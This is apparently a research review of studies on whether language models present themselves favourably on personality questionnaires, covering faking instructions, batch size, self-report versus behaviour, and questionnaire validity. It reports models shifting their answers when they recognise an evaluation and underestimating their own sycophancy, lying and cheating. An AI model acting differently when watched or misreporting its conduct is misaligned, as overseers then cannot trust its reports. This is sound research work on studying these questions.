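Ambiguity seems the better explanation for the court results. The job results need less explanation, since most models did raise their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores. The weak and inconsistent results for psychopathy could have either cause. A simple check would be to ask each model which answers the employer or court would reward. If a model identified the callous answers as advantageous but did not choose them, ambiguity could not be the reason.

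### One wording and seven models

Popa and colleagues used a single wording for each situation, citing evidence that TRAIT is not very sensitive to paraphrasing. But in Lee and colleagues' own results, averaged over eight models, 16.8% of Dark Triad answers switched between high and low when the researchers paraphrased the question. Answers to 28.1% of questions differed across three prompt templates, and 28.2% of answers switched when the researchers swapped the positions of the high and low options. Most of those models were small, and larger ones may be more consistent.

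Changes to individual answers can cancel out in a total score. Across three prompt wordings, GPT-4's baseline score for Machiavellianism stayed between 9.6% and 11.9%. But when Lee and colleagues told GPT-4 to be high in psychopathy, it scored 37.3% with one wording, 80.0% with another and 99.7% with the third. Depending on the wording, a researcher who tried only one could have concluded that GPT-4 resisted the instruction or that it complied almost completely. Differences in psychopathy scores between Popa and colleagues' seven models could partly reflect how each model reacted to one particular wording.

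They also set the temperature to 0, so a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time. This removes most of the random variation but hides how close each decision was. With two possible answers, a prompt that raises the probability of the callous one from 1% to 45% doesn't change the score, but raising it from 49% to 51% does. Weak effects of the implied incentives on the scores could therefore hide real changes in probability. Repeating the test at a higher temperature, or recording the answer probabilities, would reveal them.

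The results may not apply to current models. None of the seven models tested comes from Anthropic, and the only one from Google is Gemma 3, one of its smaller open models, rather than a Gemini model. By September 2026, OpenAI and Meta had both released newer models than the ones in the study. A limited search found no replication on these models or newer ones.

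## How favourable models' answers are without a faking instruction

Calculating closeness requires a model's default answers and its answers when explicitly instructed to fake good and to fake bad. The table below shows which of these each study collected. Three of the studies show how models describe themselves when nobody asks them to impress, although they were not experiments on faking. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (Speed, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a set of human personality tests. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) treated chatbots as psychotherapy clients and then had them fill in symptom questionnaires. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) compared how models answer as themselves with how they answer as a typical person.

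| Study | Default | Honest instruction | Fake-good | Fake-bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | – (told to pretend not to be an AI) | – | – | Explicit, as a persona with negative traits |
| Phillips and Robie | – | – | Explicit | – |
| Salecha and colleagues | Yes, with varying signs of a test | – | – | – |
| Khadangi and colleagues | – | Explicit, as a therapy client | – | – |
| Okada and colleagues | – | Explicit, as invented characters | Explicit, as invented characters | – |
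| Plisiecki and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – |
| Popa and colleagues | Yes, with a promise of privacy | – | Implicit | Implicit and explicit |

A dash marks a condition missing from the reported results. No row has a default score alongside scores from explicit instructions to fake good and to fake bad. A wider search found no such study either, though it may have missed papers from autumn 2026. Popa and colleagues come closest, lacking only an explicit instruction to look good. So nobody has yet directly measured whether default answers are closer to fake-good or fake-bad ones, and the evidence on how favourable default answers are comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

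### One statement at a time, or twenty

Salecha and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's default answers depend on how many questions it sees at once. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the design is still useful. They took 100 IPIP statements about the Big Five and presented them in batches of between one and 20, opening a new session for each batch. The models rated every statement from 1 to 5, following instructions like those that people receive. These are GPT-4's average scores over 30 trials:

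| Trait | One statement per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | -1.11 |

When the prompt contained more statements, GPT-4's scores on every trait moved in the favourable direction, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. People who are told to fake good on rated statements typically shift by less, about 0.75.

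Part of the reason is that GPT-4's answers started near the middle of the scale, so they could shift a long way. Those starting answers are hard to interpret. A model might choose 3 for "Get stressed out easily" because it describes itself as moderately stressed, or because 3 is the closest option to "not applicable". If GPT-4 often chose 3 for the second reason, its answers to single statements were noncommittal rather than more candid than its answers to twenty.

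The other models shifted less. When the number of statements per prompt rose from one to ten, the average shift was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2. Newer and larger models generally shifted more. The paper's abstract gives 1.20 for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, but those figures are based on different numbers of statements per prompt.

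Salecha and colleagues think that the models shift because they detect that they are being evaluated. When shown five randomly chosen statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Recognition can't fully explain the shift, because Claude 3 recognized the survey about as reliably as GPT-4 but changed its answers much less. In a more direct test, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and then showed it a single statement. This had roughly the same effect as showing it five statements without naming the survey, so the shift doesn't require a long prompt.

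### Paraphrases, item order and reversed statements

GPT-4's answers shifted similarly when the statements were paraphrased or reordered, which makes it less likely that the shift came from memorizing the published questionnaire and the usual answers to it. The shift also persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

Acquiescence was a more serious concern, since a model that agrees more readily as the list grows would score higher on any trait where agreeing with most statements raises the score. Salecha and colleagues tested this with one version of the questionnaire in which agreeing with any statement raised the trait score and another in which it lowered the score. The shift was 1.15 human standard deviations in the first version and 0.54 in the same direction in the second, whereas acquiescence alone should have reversed it. If the effects of desirability and acquiescence add together,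 and reversing a statement changes nothing else, desirability accounts for roughly 0.85, the average of the two figures. Negated statements may also be harder to process, so the true split could be different.

These results make GPT-4's default score hard to summarise as a single number. If faking instructions could move its answers to the ends of the scale on every trait, its closeness averaged over the five traits would be 0.57 with one statement per prompt and 0.77 with twenty. Both sets of answers are defaults, and there is no more reason to treat one as the real default than the other.

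Researchers at least need to use the same batch size in every condition. If they collected default answers one at a time and fake-good answers twenty at a time, they would count the effect of batch size as faking. An instruction to make a good impression also reveals that somebody is assessing the answers, so some of the shift it produces might be the shift that GPT-4 showed when the prompt merely named the survey. A second default condition, which names the test but gives no instruction to fake, would separate the two effects.

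### Newer models do not all move the same way

Khadangi and colleagues made a similar comparison with models from late 2025: ChatGPT running a GPT-5-class model, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0. They first held long conversations in which they played the therapist and the model played the client. Then they gave the model symptom questionnaires, either one question per prompt or all at once, and asked it to answer honestly as the client. One questionnaire, the GAD-7, scores anxiety from 0 to 21, and high scores are unfavourable.

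| Model | One question per prompt | Whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, instant | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok, when given the whole test, frequently named it and then gave answers that showed few or no symptoms. On a questionnaire about worry, the score of ChatGPT with extended thinking fell from 80, the highest possible, to 16, the lowest. GPT-4 did something similar two years earlier. Gemini's answers became less favourable, so a recognizable test doesn't have the same effect on every model.

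The figures need some caution because they come from a role that invites talk of distress, and there is only one score per condition, with no measure of how much repeated runs would vary. The paper's discussion also attributes some of ChatGPT's higher anxiety scores to the whole-questionnaire prompts, which contradicts its table and abstract. Claude would not take the client's role or answer the questionnaires as if they described its own inner life, so it has no scores to compare.

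Plisiecki and colleagues put each statement in a separate session to minimise signs of a test. They asked 41 models to answer as themselves and as a typical person, scoring agreement from 0 to 1. One of their scales covers things that assistants usually disclaim, such as distress, loss of control, personal flaws and a desire for power. Among the quarter of models with the lowest scores on this scale, average agreement with statements about distress was 0.19 when they answered as themselves and 0.47 when they simulated a person. In the highest quarter, the figures were 0.54 and 0.58. Some models describe themselves as far less troubled than the typical person they simulate, even when they see one statement at a time, while others answer almost the same way in both roles. Real people might answer differently from the simulated ones.

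A second scale covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, which assistants tend to claim. Models that scored higher on this scale were slightly more likely to admit distress, with a weak positive correlation of 0.27 between the two scales. The correlation should have been negative if models differed mainly in how favourably they present themselves. Claiming good qualities and denying bad ones therefore seem to be separate tendencies in models, and a single figure for how favourable a model's default answers are would hide the difference.

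Plisiecki and colleagues also found that default answers can be very consistent when the procedure stays the same. When they repeated the same statements after eight months, the models' scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.93. But when they asked models to report on their own functional equivalent of each state, instead of answering as themselves, the models' ranking changed considerably. Scores under the two wordings correlated at 0.60 on the distress scale and 0.43 on the warmth scale.

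Changing the type of question can matter even more. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) measured the same traits with direct statements and with scenarios. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was -0.07, so a model's position on one did not predict its position on the other. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because for seven models that disclose the probability of each possible answer, scores calculated from those probabilities matched the scores from 30 repeated runs almost perfectly. A model that looks favourable on the scenarios Popa and colleagues used might therefore look ordinary on IPIP statements.

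### A questionnaire about impression management

Another approach is to give the model a scale that psychologists built to detect favourable self-presentation. In 2023, Speed gave GPT models the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which scores impression management and self-deception separately. Compared with human norms, the models scored high on impression management and low on self-deception.

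The result is weak evidence of self-presentation, because a claim never to swear is unlikely to be true of a person but fairly likely to be true of a chatbot trained to be polite. Speed also had to ask the models to pretend that they were not AI. GPT-3.5 sometimes explained that it had created a persona from positive human traits, so its baseline partly reflected that persona.

The models' other answers were not all flattering either. GPT-3.5's self-esteem scores were mostly low, and its neuroticism score was 3.25, slightly above the human average, in every run, including the one in which Speed asked it for a persona with negative traits. Its other Big Five scores became much less favourable in that run.

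### What the Dark Triad scores imply

The experiment by Popa and colleagues allows a firmer calculation. It has no explicit fake-good score, but its default and explicit fake-bad scores are enough to set a minimum for closeness.

When explicitly ordered to appear ruthless, most models scored more than 70 points higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism than they did by default, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their default scores must therefore have been below 30. Closeness is this rise divided by the faking range, which is at most 100 points, so it must be above 0.70 for any fake-good score lower than the fake-bad one.

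For most combinations of scores the limit is higher still. The fake-good score cannot fall below zero, so its distance from the fake-bad score cannot be greater than the fake-bad score itself:

closeness ≥ (fake-bad - default) / fake-bad

Some invented scores show how the limit changes:

| Default | Explicit fake-bad | Rise | Lowest possible closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 100 | 71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 92 | 72 | 0.78 |
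| 10 | 82 | 72 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 74 | 72 | 0.97 |

The limit on closeness comes partly from the scale, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the models' default answers were close to ideal. A model with a default score of 29 gives manipulative or self-important advice in more than a quarter of the scenarios, which few people would consider a good impression. Its closeness is still at least 0.71 because the fake-bad score is so far away. Decent people would probably choose mostly benign answers too, and if they could imitate a ruthless executive, their closeness would also be high. We can't tell whether the models' closeness is unusual without human scores on the same questions.

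The limit also depends on how forcefully the model is told to give bad answers. Suppose a model scores 20 by default and 92 when ordered to appear ruthless. Its closeness is then at least 72 / 92, or 0.78. If a vaguer prompt had raised its score only to 35, the limit would be 15 / 35, or 0.43, even though the default answers were the same.

The fake-good scores that Popa and colleagues collected cannot replace the lower limit with an exact figure, because their prompts only implied that good answers would be an advantage. If the same model scored 8 under such a prompt, its closeness would appear to be 72 / 84, or 0.86. An explicit instruction to look good might lower the score to zero and closeness to 0.78, or it might change nothing. There is not even a lower limit for the Big Five, because none of the studies in the table that recorded default Big Five scores also told the models to fake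 bad.

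## Whether answers close to the fake-good profile show built-in self-presentation

Suppose a study collected the missing scores and found that a model's default answers nearly match its fake-good ones. It would be tempting to reason like this:

1. The model's default answers match its fake-good answers.
2. Self-presentation produces its fake-good answers.
3. So self-presentation produces its default answers.

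Default answers close to the fake-good profile do not by themselves show built-in self-presentation, because matching answers can have different causes. A woman who really is calm, diligent and kind gives much the same answers when she is being honest as when she is trying to impress an employer. The argument holds only if nothing except self-presentation could produce such favourable answers, which is false for people.

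A match could still be evidence of built-in self-presentation if it is more common in models with that tendency than in models without it. The evidence is weaker the more often other causes produce a match. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having the tendency, and 90% of models with it would show a match. If 80% of models without it would also show one, finding a match would raise the chance only to 53%. If just 10% of them would, it would raise the chance to 90%.

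"Built-in self-presentation" here means a tendency, acquired in training, to give an answer because it is favourable rather than because it matches the model's behaviour. A model with this tendency should describe itself more favourably than its behaviour warrants. Comparing its default answers with the fake-good profile cannot reveal this, because the comparison does not include behaviour.

### Perhaps the favourable answers are accurate

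Developers train chatbots to be polite, patient and helpful, so a chatbot that agrees with "Respect others" may be describing its own output correctly. If that is the whole explanation, its behaviour should match its answers.

*The Personality Illusion* compares questionnaire answers with behavior in 12 instruction-tuned models, from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in questionnaires about the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one task, a model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing rewards against penalties. Another tests for sycophancy, or giving way to the user, by having the model answer a moral dilemma and then showing it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measure stereotyping and whether the model's stated confidence matches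 its accuracy.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction psychologists have found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all the links, significant or not, only the largest Qwen model matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

These results are a good reason not to predict a model's behaviour from its Big Five scores, but they do not show that the scores are too favourable. The analysis of each model relies on differences between its own runs, so a model that described itself as kind and acted kindly in every run would be accurate but show no correlation. The expected directions also come from human research, in which agreeable people are more willing to give way, whereas a model could be kind and still stick to its opinion.

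Several of the same researchers later questioned the choice of questionnaire in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They point out that broad traits predict particular acts poorly even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20, so they also asked 11 models about the task itself, for instance whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. When the models answered these questions and did the task in the same conversation, their answers correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is within the human range. Their Big Five scores again predicted almost nothing about their behaviour.

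A model that can see its earlier answers may act to match them, so a correlation within one conversation does not prove that the answers described an existing tendency. In separate conversations, the link between stated intentions and sycophancy collapsed. For stereotyping, even within one conversation, the more strongly a model's answers expressed an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its choices were, with a correlation of -0.59. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative link, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern, but the more admirable answers still went with worse behaviour.

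Models' self-reports still match their behavior poorly when the questionnaire covers chatbot traits instead of human ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used 300 statements about things chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings correlated with the models' self-reports at only 0.09 on average. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar mismatch between how much 25 models agreed with statements and what they chose in scenarios derived from those statements.

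All these studies mainly test whether self-reports rise and fall with behaviour. To find out whether the self-reports are too favourable, a researcher needs to measure both on the same scale. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did so by asking models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way. They used nine behavioural tests, including sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They tested nine models from six laboratories, and ran three of the models both with and without extra reasoning. Each test had many conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

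When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour across conditions at 0.04. They also underestimated their harmful behaviour, by 0.19 on average (19 percentage points for an ordinary rate) and by 0.42 on PropensityBench, a test of dangerous misuse. This partly explains the poor correlation. Llama 3.3, for instance, predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject, so its predictions could not show which subjects were riskier.

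This is direct evidence that favourable self-reports are inaccurate, at least about misconduct. It is less direct evidence about the Big Five, because nobody has established how often a model must behave carelessly before its claim to be conscientious becomes false.

### When the scale or the instruction produces the match

Default and fake-good scores can match because the default answers are already at the most favourable end of the scale. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a questionnaire that included eight statements about cruelty, such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt". It answered "not at all like me" to all eight in each of 401 runs. An instruction to look good could not have improved those answers, and an honest, decent person would probably have given them too.

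Statements that are harder to agree with would test this explanation. If the model's default answers were also extreme on those, a lack of room on the ordinary questionnaire could not fully explain the match.

The scores will also match if the model ignores the instruction to impress. Okada and colleagues' results make this somewhat less likely, since all nine of their models followed the instruction on rated statements when playing characters with room to improve. But a model that follows it when playing an anxious character might still ignore it when answering as itself.

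One way to check whether weak instruction-following explains the match would be to describe a job whose ideal applicant differs from the model's default profile. A lighthouse keeper, for example, should be happy to spend weeks alone, so a model that follows faking instructions should describe itself as less extraverted when applying for that job. If it did so, yet barely changed its default answers when told to make a good general impression, then weak instruction-following would not explain the match. Popa and colleagues' instruction to appear ruthless is a similar check in the unfavourable direction, but a model may comply with one kind of faking instruction and not another.

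### A stock good character

Okada and colleagues describe the fake-good profile as a stereotypical "good person" who is kind, diligent, sociable, curious and calm. A model might give the same stock description by default, having learned in training how helpful assistants are supposed to sound. Its answers would then be favourable because they describe a good character rather than the model itself.

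The two explanations predict different results when a model is asked the same question about "you" and about AI assistants in general. A model with only a stock picture of AI assistants should give the same answer to both versions, while a model with built-in self-presentation should give a more favourable answer about itself.

Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison. They also gave the models the exact questions from the behavioural tests, and checked whether other models could supply better predictions. The table gives each prediction's average correlation with a model's measured behaviour.

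| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, from the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

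Predictions were no more accurate when the question was about the model itself. When a model predicted its own behaviour from the exact questions, its predictions correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Larger models did not clearly do better. These models' self-descriptions were therefore mostly a general picture of AI assistants, as expected under the stock-character explanation.

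But that explanation does not account for how favourable the answers were. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were shown the exact questions, the gap was 0.09. On a test of ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. On a discrimination test whose scale had no good or bad end, their predictions for themselves and for AI agents in general did not differ. This link between the gap and desirability is the best evidence in these studies for built-in self-presentation, and it comes from comparing answers about different subjects, not from how close the answers are to the fake-good profile.

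This analysis calls for caution because Blandfort and Pawar added it after seeing the test results and present it as descriptive. A model may also have learned two descriptions, one of AI agents in general, drawn partly from accounts of their failures, and another of itself as a well-behaved product. That would explain the gap without any separate tendency to flatter itself. But if the model's description of itself is more favourable than its behaviour, a learned habit of giving that description would be built-in self-presentation in the sense used here, not a rival explanation.

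Blandfort and Pawar also looked for signs that the models were withholding information. When they asked which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour, instead of asking for a rate, the average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22, and on PropensityBench from 0.00 to 0.21. This could mean that direct questions suppress information, but comparing two situations may also be easier than estimating a rate. They also tried a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list are true, so that no single admission is visible. People sometimes admit more this way. The models' answers did not become more informative, which counts against deliberate concealment, though Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

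### Whether the questionnaire measures a trait at all

A model's answers can be accurate or flattering only if the model has traits for them to describe. Peereboom and colleagues doubt that human questionnaires measure such traits in models. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and ran them about 400 times each on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They then used factor analysis to identify groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. If ten statements measure extraversion, for example, respondents who agree with one should tend to agree with the others.

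People's answers to the main questionnaire mostly formed the expected groups. But for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one group consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, whatever trait they were supposed to measure. GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little to analyse. The correlation between scores for honesty and humility and scores for sadistic cruelty was 0.40 for GPT-3.5, but -0.33 for people.

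The averages alone do not show any of this. The three models scored higher than the people on extraversion, agreeableness and openness, which looks like an ordinary favourable profile. Peereboom and colleagues argue that such averages can create an illusion of human traits.

They partly acknowledge a weakness in their evidence, which is that they treat repeated runs of one model as a population. There is no reason to expect random differences between runs to be structured like personality differences between people. The models they tested are also old. In the newer models that *The Personality Illusion* studied, instruction tuning made the relationships between traits more like those in people. For instance, models with higher self-regulation scores tended to score higher on conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism.

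However, a questionnaire's wording can lead a model to answer coherently even if it lacks the disposition being measured. A model that recognizes "has a forgiving nature" as a statement about agreeableness, for example, can answer it in line with the other agreeableness statements. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open models and found that they were good at identifying what questionnaire statements measured. The models' average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms, was between 0.69 and 0.83, depending on the questionnaire.

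Song and colleagues then rewrote 84 statements to make the trait less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They measured how much of the variation in a model's answers depended on the trait each statement was meant to measure. The chance level is the amount expected if traits were assigned to statements at random.

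| Questionnaire | Original wording | Reworded | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five (44 statements) | 49% | 24% | 9% |
| Personal values (40 statements) | 53% | 43% | 23% |

On the Big Five questionnaire, the rewording weakened the structure in all eight models and removed more than 60% of the structure above the chance level. On the values questionnaire, it removed about a third, which was not statistically significant.

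This is good evidence that recognizable wording helps create a coherent profile. It is weaker evidence that such wording makes the answers more favourable, since a model could answer less consistently without answering less favourably. The rewording may also have changed what some statements mean. For example, being talkative is neutral or mildly attractive, but someone who keeps talking when everyone else has finished may be tiresome. The models could still identify the traits fairly often, so the experiment reduced the cues without eliminating them.

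Song and colleagues also compared the models' questionnaire answers with what the models were likely to write to users. They took 104 real questions, each with five possible replies, and calculated how probable each reply was for each model. Earlier research with 681 people had linked many of the replies to particular values and traits. A model's traits ranked similarly on two Big Five questionnaires, with an average correlation of 0.77. The ranking from the longer questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking from the replies, although a ranking of five traits is a crude measure.

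People's questionnaire scores did help predict which replies they would identify with, so the mismatch does not seem to come from a poor choice of replies. But the method covers only prepared replies, so it does not show how the models behave when they write freely.

Instruction tuning also affected the questionnaires and the replies differently. Across four pairs of models, each a base model and its tuned version, questionnaire scores for prosocial values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. The corresponding scores from the replies rose in seven and fell in five. Tuning therefore seems to increase favourable self-descriptions more reliably than it increases the matching replies. Built-in self-presentation would produce this pattern, but the evidence is limited to 12 comparisons from four pairs.

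*The Personality Illusion* similarly found that tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than base models. It found no significant difference in conscientiousness or extraversion. The paper seems to misread a regression coefficient when it puts the difference in openness at about 1.5 standard deviations. The coefficient measures how well openness separates tuned models from base models, not how far apart their averages are.

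If a questionnaire measures no trait in a model, the model's default answers cannot exaggerate one. They may still be favourable and match the fake-good answers, but the match would show only that the two sets of answers are similar. It would be wrong to call the model less agreeable than its answers suggest, because it would have no level of agreeableness to compare them with. Researchers would have to compare each answer with a specific behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar did.

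Popa and colleagues consider it inappropriate to give human questionnaires directly to models, because the questionnaires assume introspection and stable internal states. They therefore used TRAIT, but its scenarios still assume that Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy are sensible categories for a model's behaviour.

The case against human questionnaires is therefore strong when a researcher wants to infer a model's general character from its scores, but weaker for narrower questions. Kocielnik and colleagues' results within a single conversation suggest that a questionnaire can sometimes predict behaviour if its items are about that behaviour. Researchers then have to validate the questionnaire separately for each task, because one that predicts honesty may not predict sycophancy.

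### What a wide faking range shows

A wide faking range is also easy to overinterpret. If a model's Machiavellianism score rises sharply when it is told to appear ruthless, the model may have a talent for managing impressions, or it may just do whatever the prompt asks.

Prompts unrelated to making an impression also greatly change questionnaire scores. *The Personality Illusion* gave models an agreeable or a self-disciplined persona, and questionnaire scores clearly distinguished these models from those without a persona. In the models' behaviour, however, the agreeable persona had weak and inconsistent effects on sycophancy, and the self-disciplined one had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

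Song and colleagues found much the same with demographic personas. When they told models to answer as, for example, an older or a right-wing person, the models' answers about their values usually shifted in the same directions as real group differences in a large European survey. The average resemblance was 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no resemblance. But the shifts were more than three times as large as the real differences, relative to the spread of each profile. In the models' likely replies to users, the resemblance was -0.03.

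A researcher could use a control instruction to separate faking from general compliance. For example, the prompt could tell the model to answer as someone with a low agreeableness score, without mentioning an impression, an employer or a goal. If the score fell as far as it did under a fake-bad instruction, the range between fake-good and fake-bad scores would not be evidence of anything specific to faking. For a fair comparison, the two instructions would need to be equally explicit about the trait.

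Closeness is measured as a fraction of the faking range, which limits what it can show. A closeness of 0.9 means that the default answers are near those the model gives when it complies with a request to look good, but it doesn't establish that the same process produces both.

### The case for a stress test

Okada and colleagues use the fake-good instruction as a "controlled stress test" of a questionnaire. This use avoids most of these objections because it measures how far a score moves under pressure and doesn't try to explain the default score. On rated statements, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly, compared with only four on matched pairs. We can conclude that a model's ratings are easier to manipulate than its choices between matched statements without deciding whether the model has a personality.

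That matters when a company has instructed its chatbot to appear warm and trustworthy, because the instruction may still apply while an auditor tests the chatbot. If such an instruction can raise an agreeableness score by a full point, the auditor should give little weight to a half-point difference between two chatbots. Okada and colleagues recommend reporting a profile along with how susceptible it is to this kind of distortion.

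Like instructed faking in people, a stress test measures what can happen, not how often it does. It also doesn't find the largest possible shift, since another wording might move the scores further. Okada and colleagues suggest using the same measure in more natural settings, where nobody asks the model to fake but it treats the survey as an evaluation. That would bring the design closer to the question about default answers, but it would also bring back the rival explanations, because researchers would still need to check any change in the answers against behaviour before calling the more favourable set less accurate.
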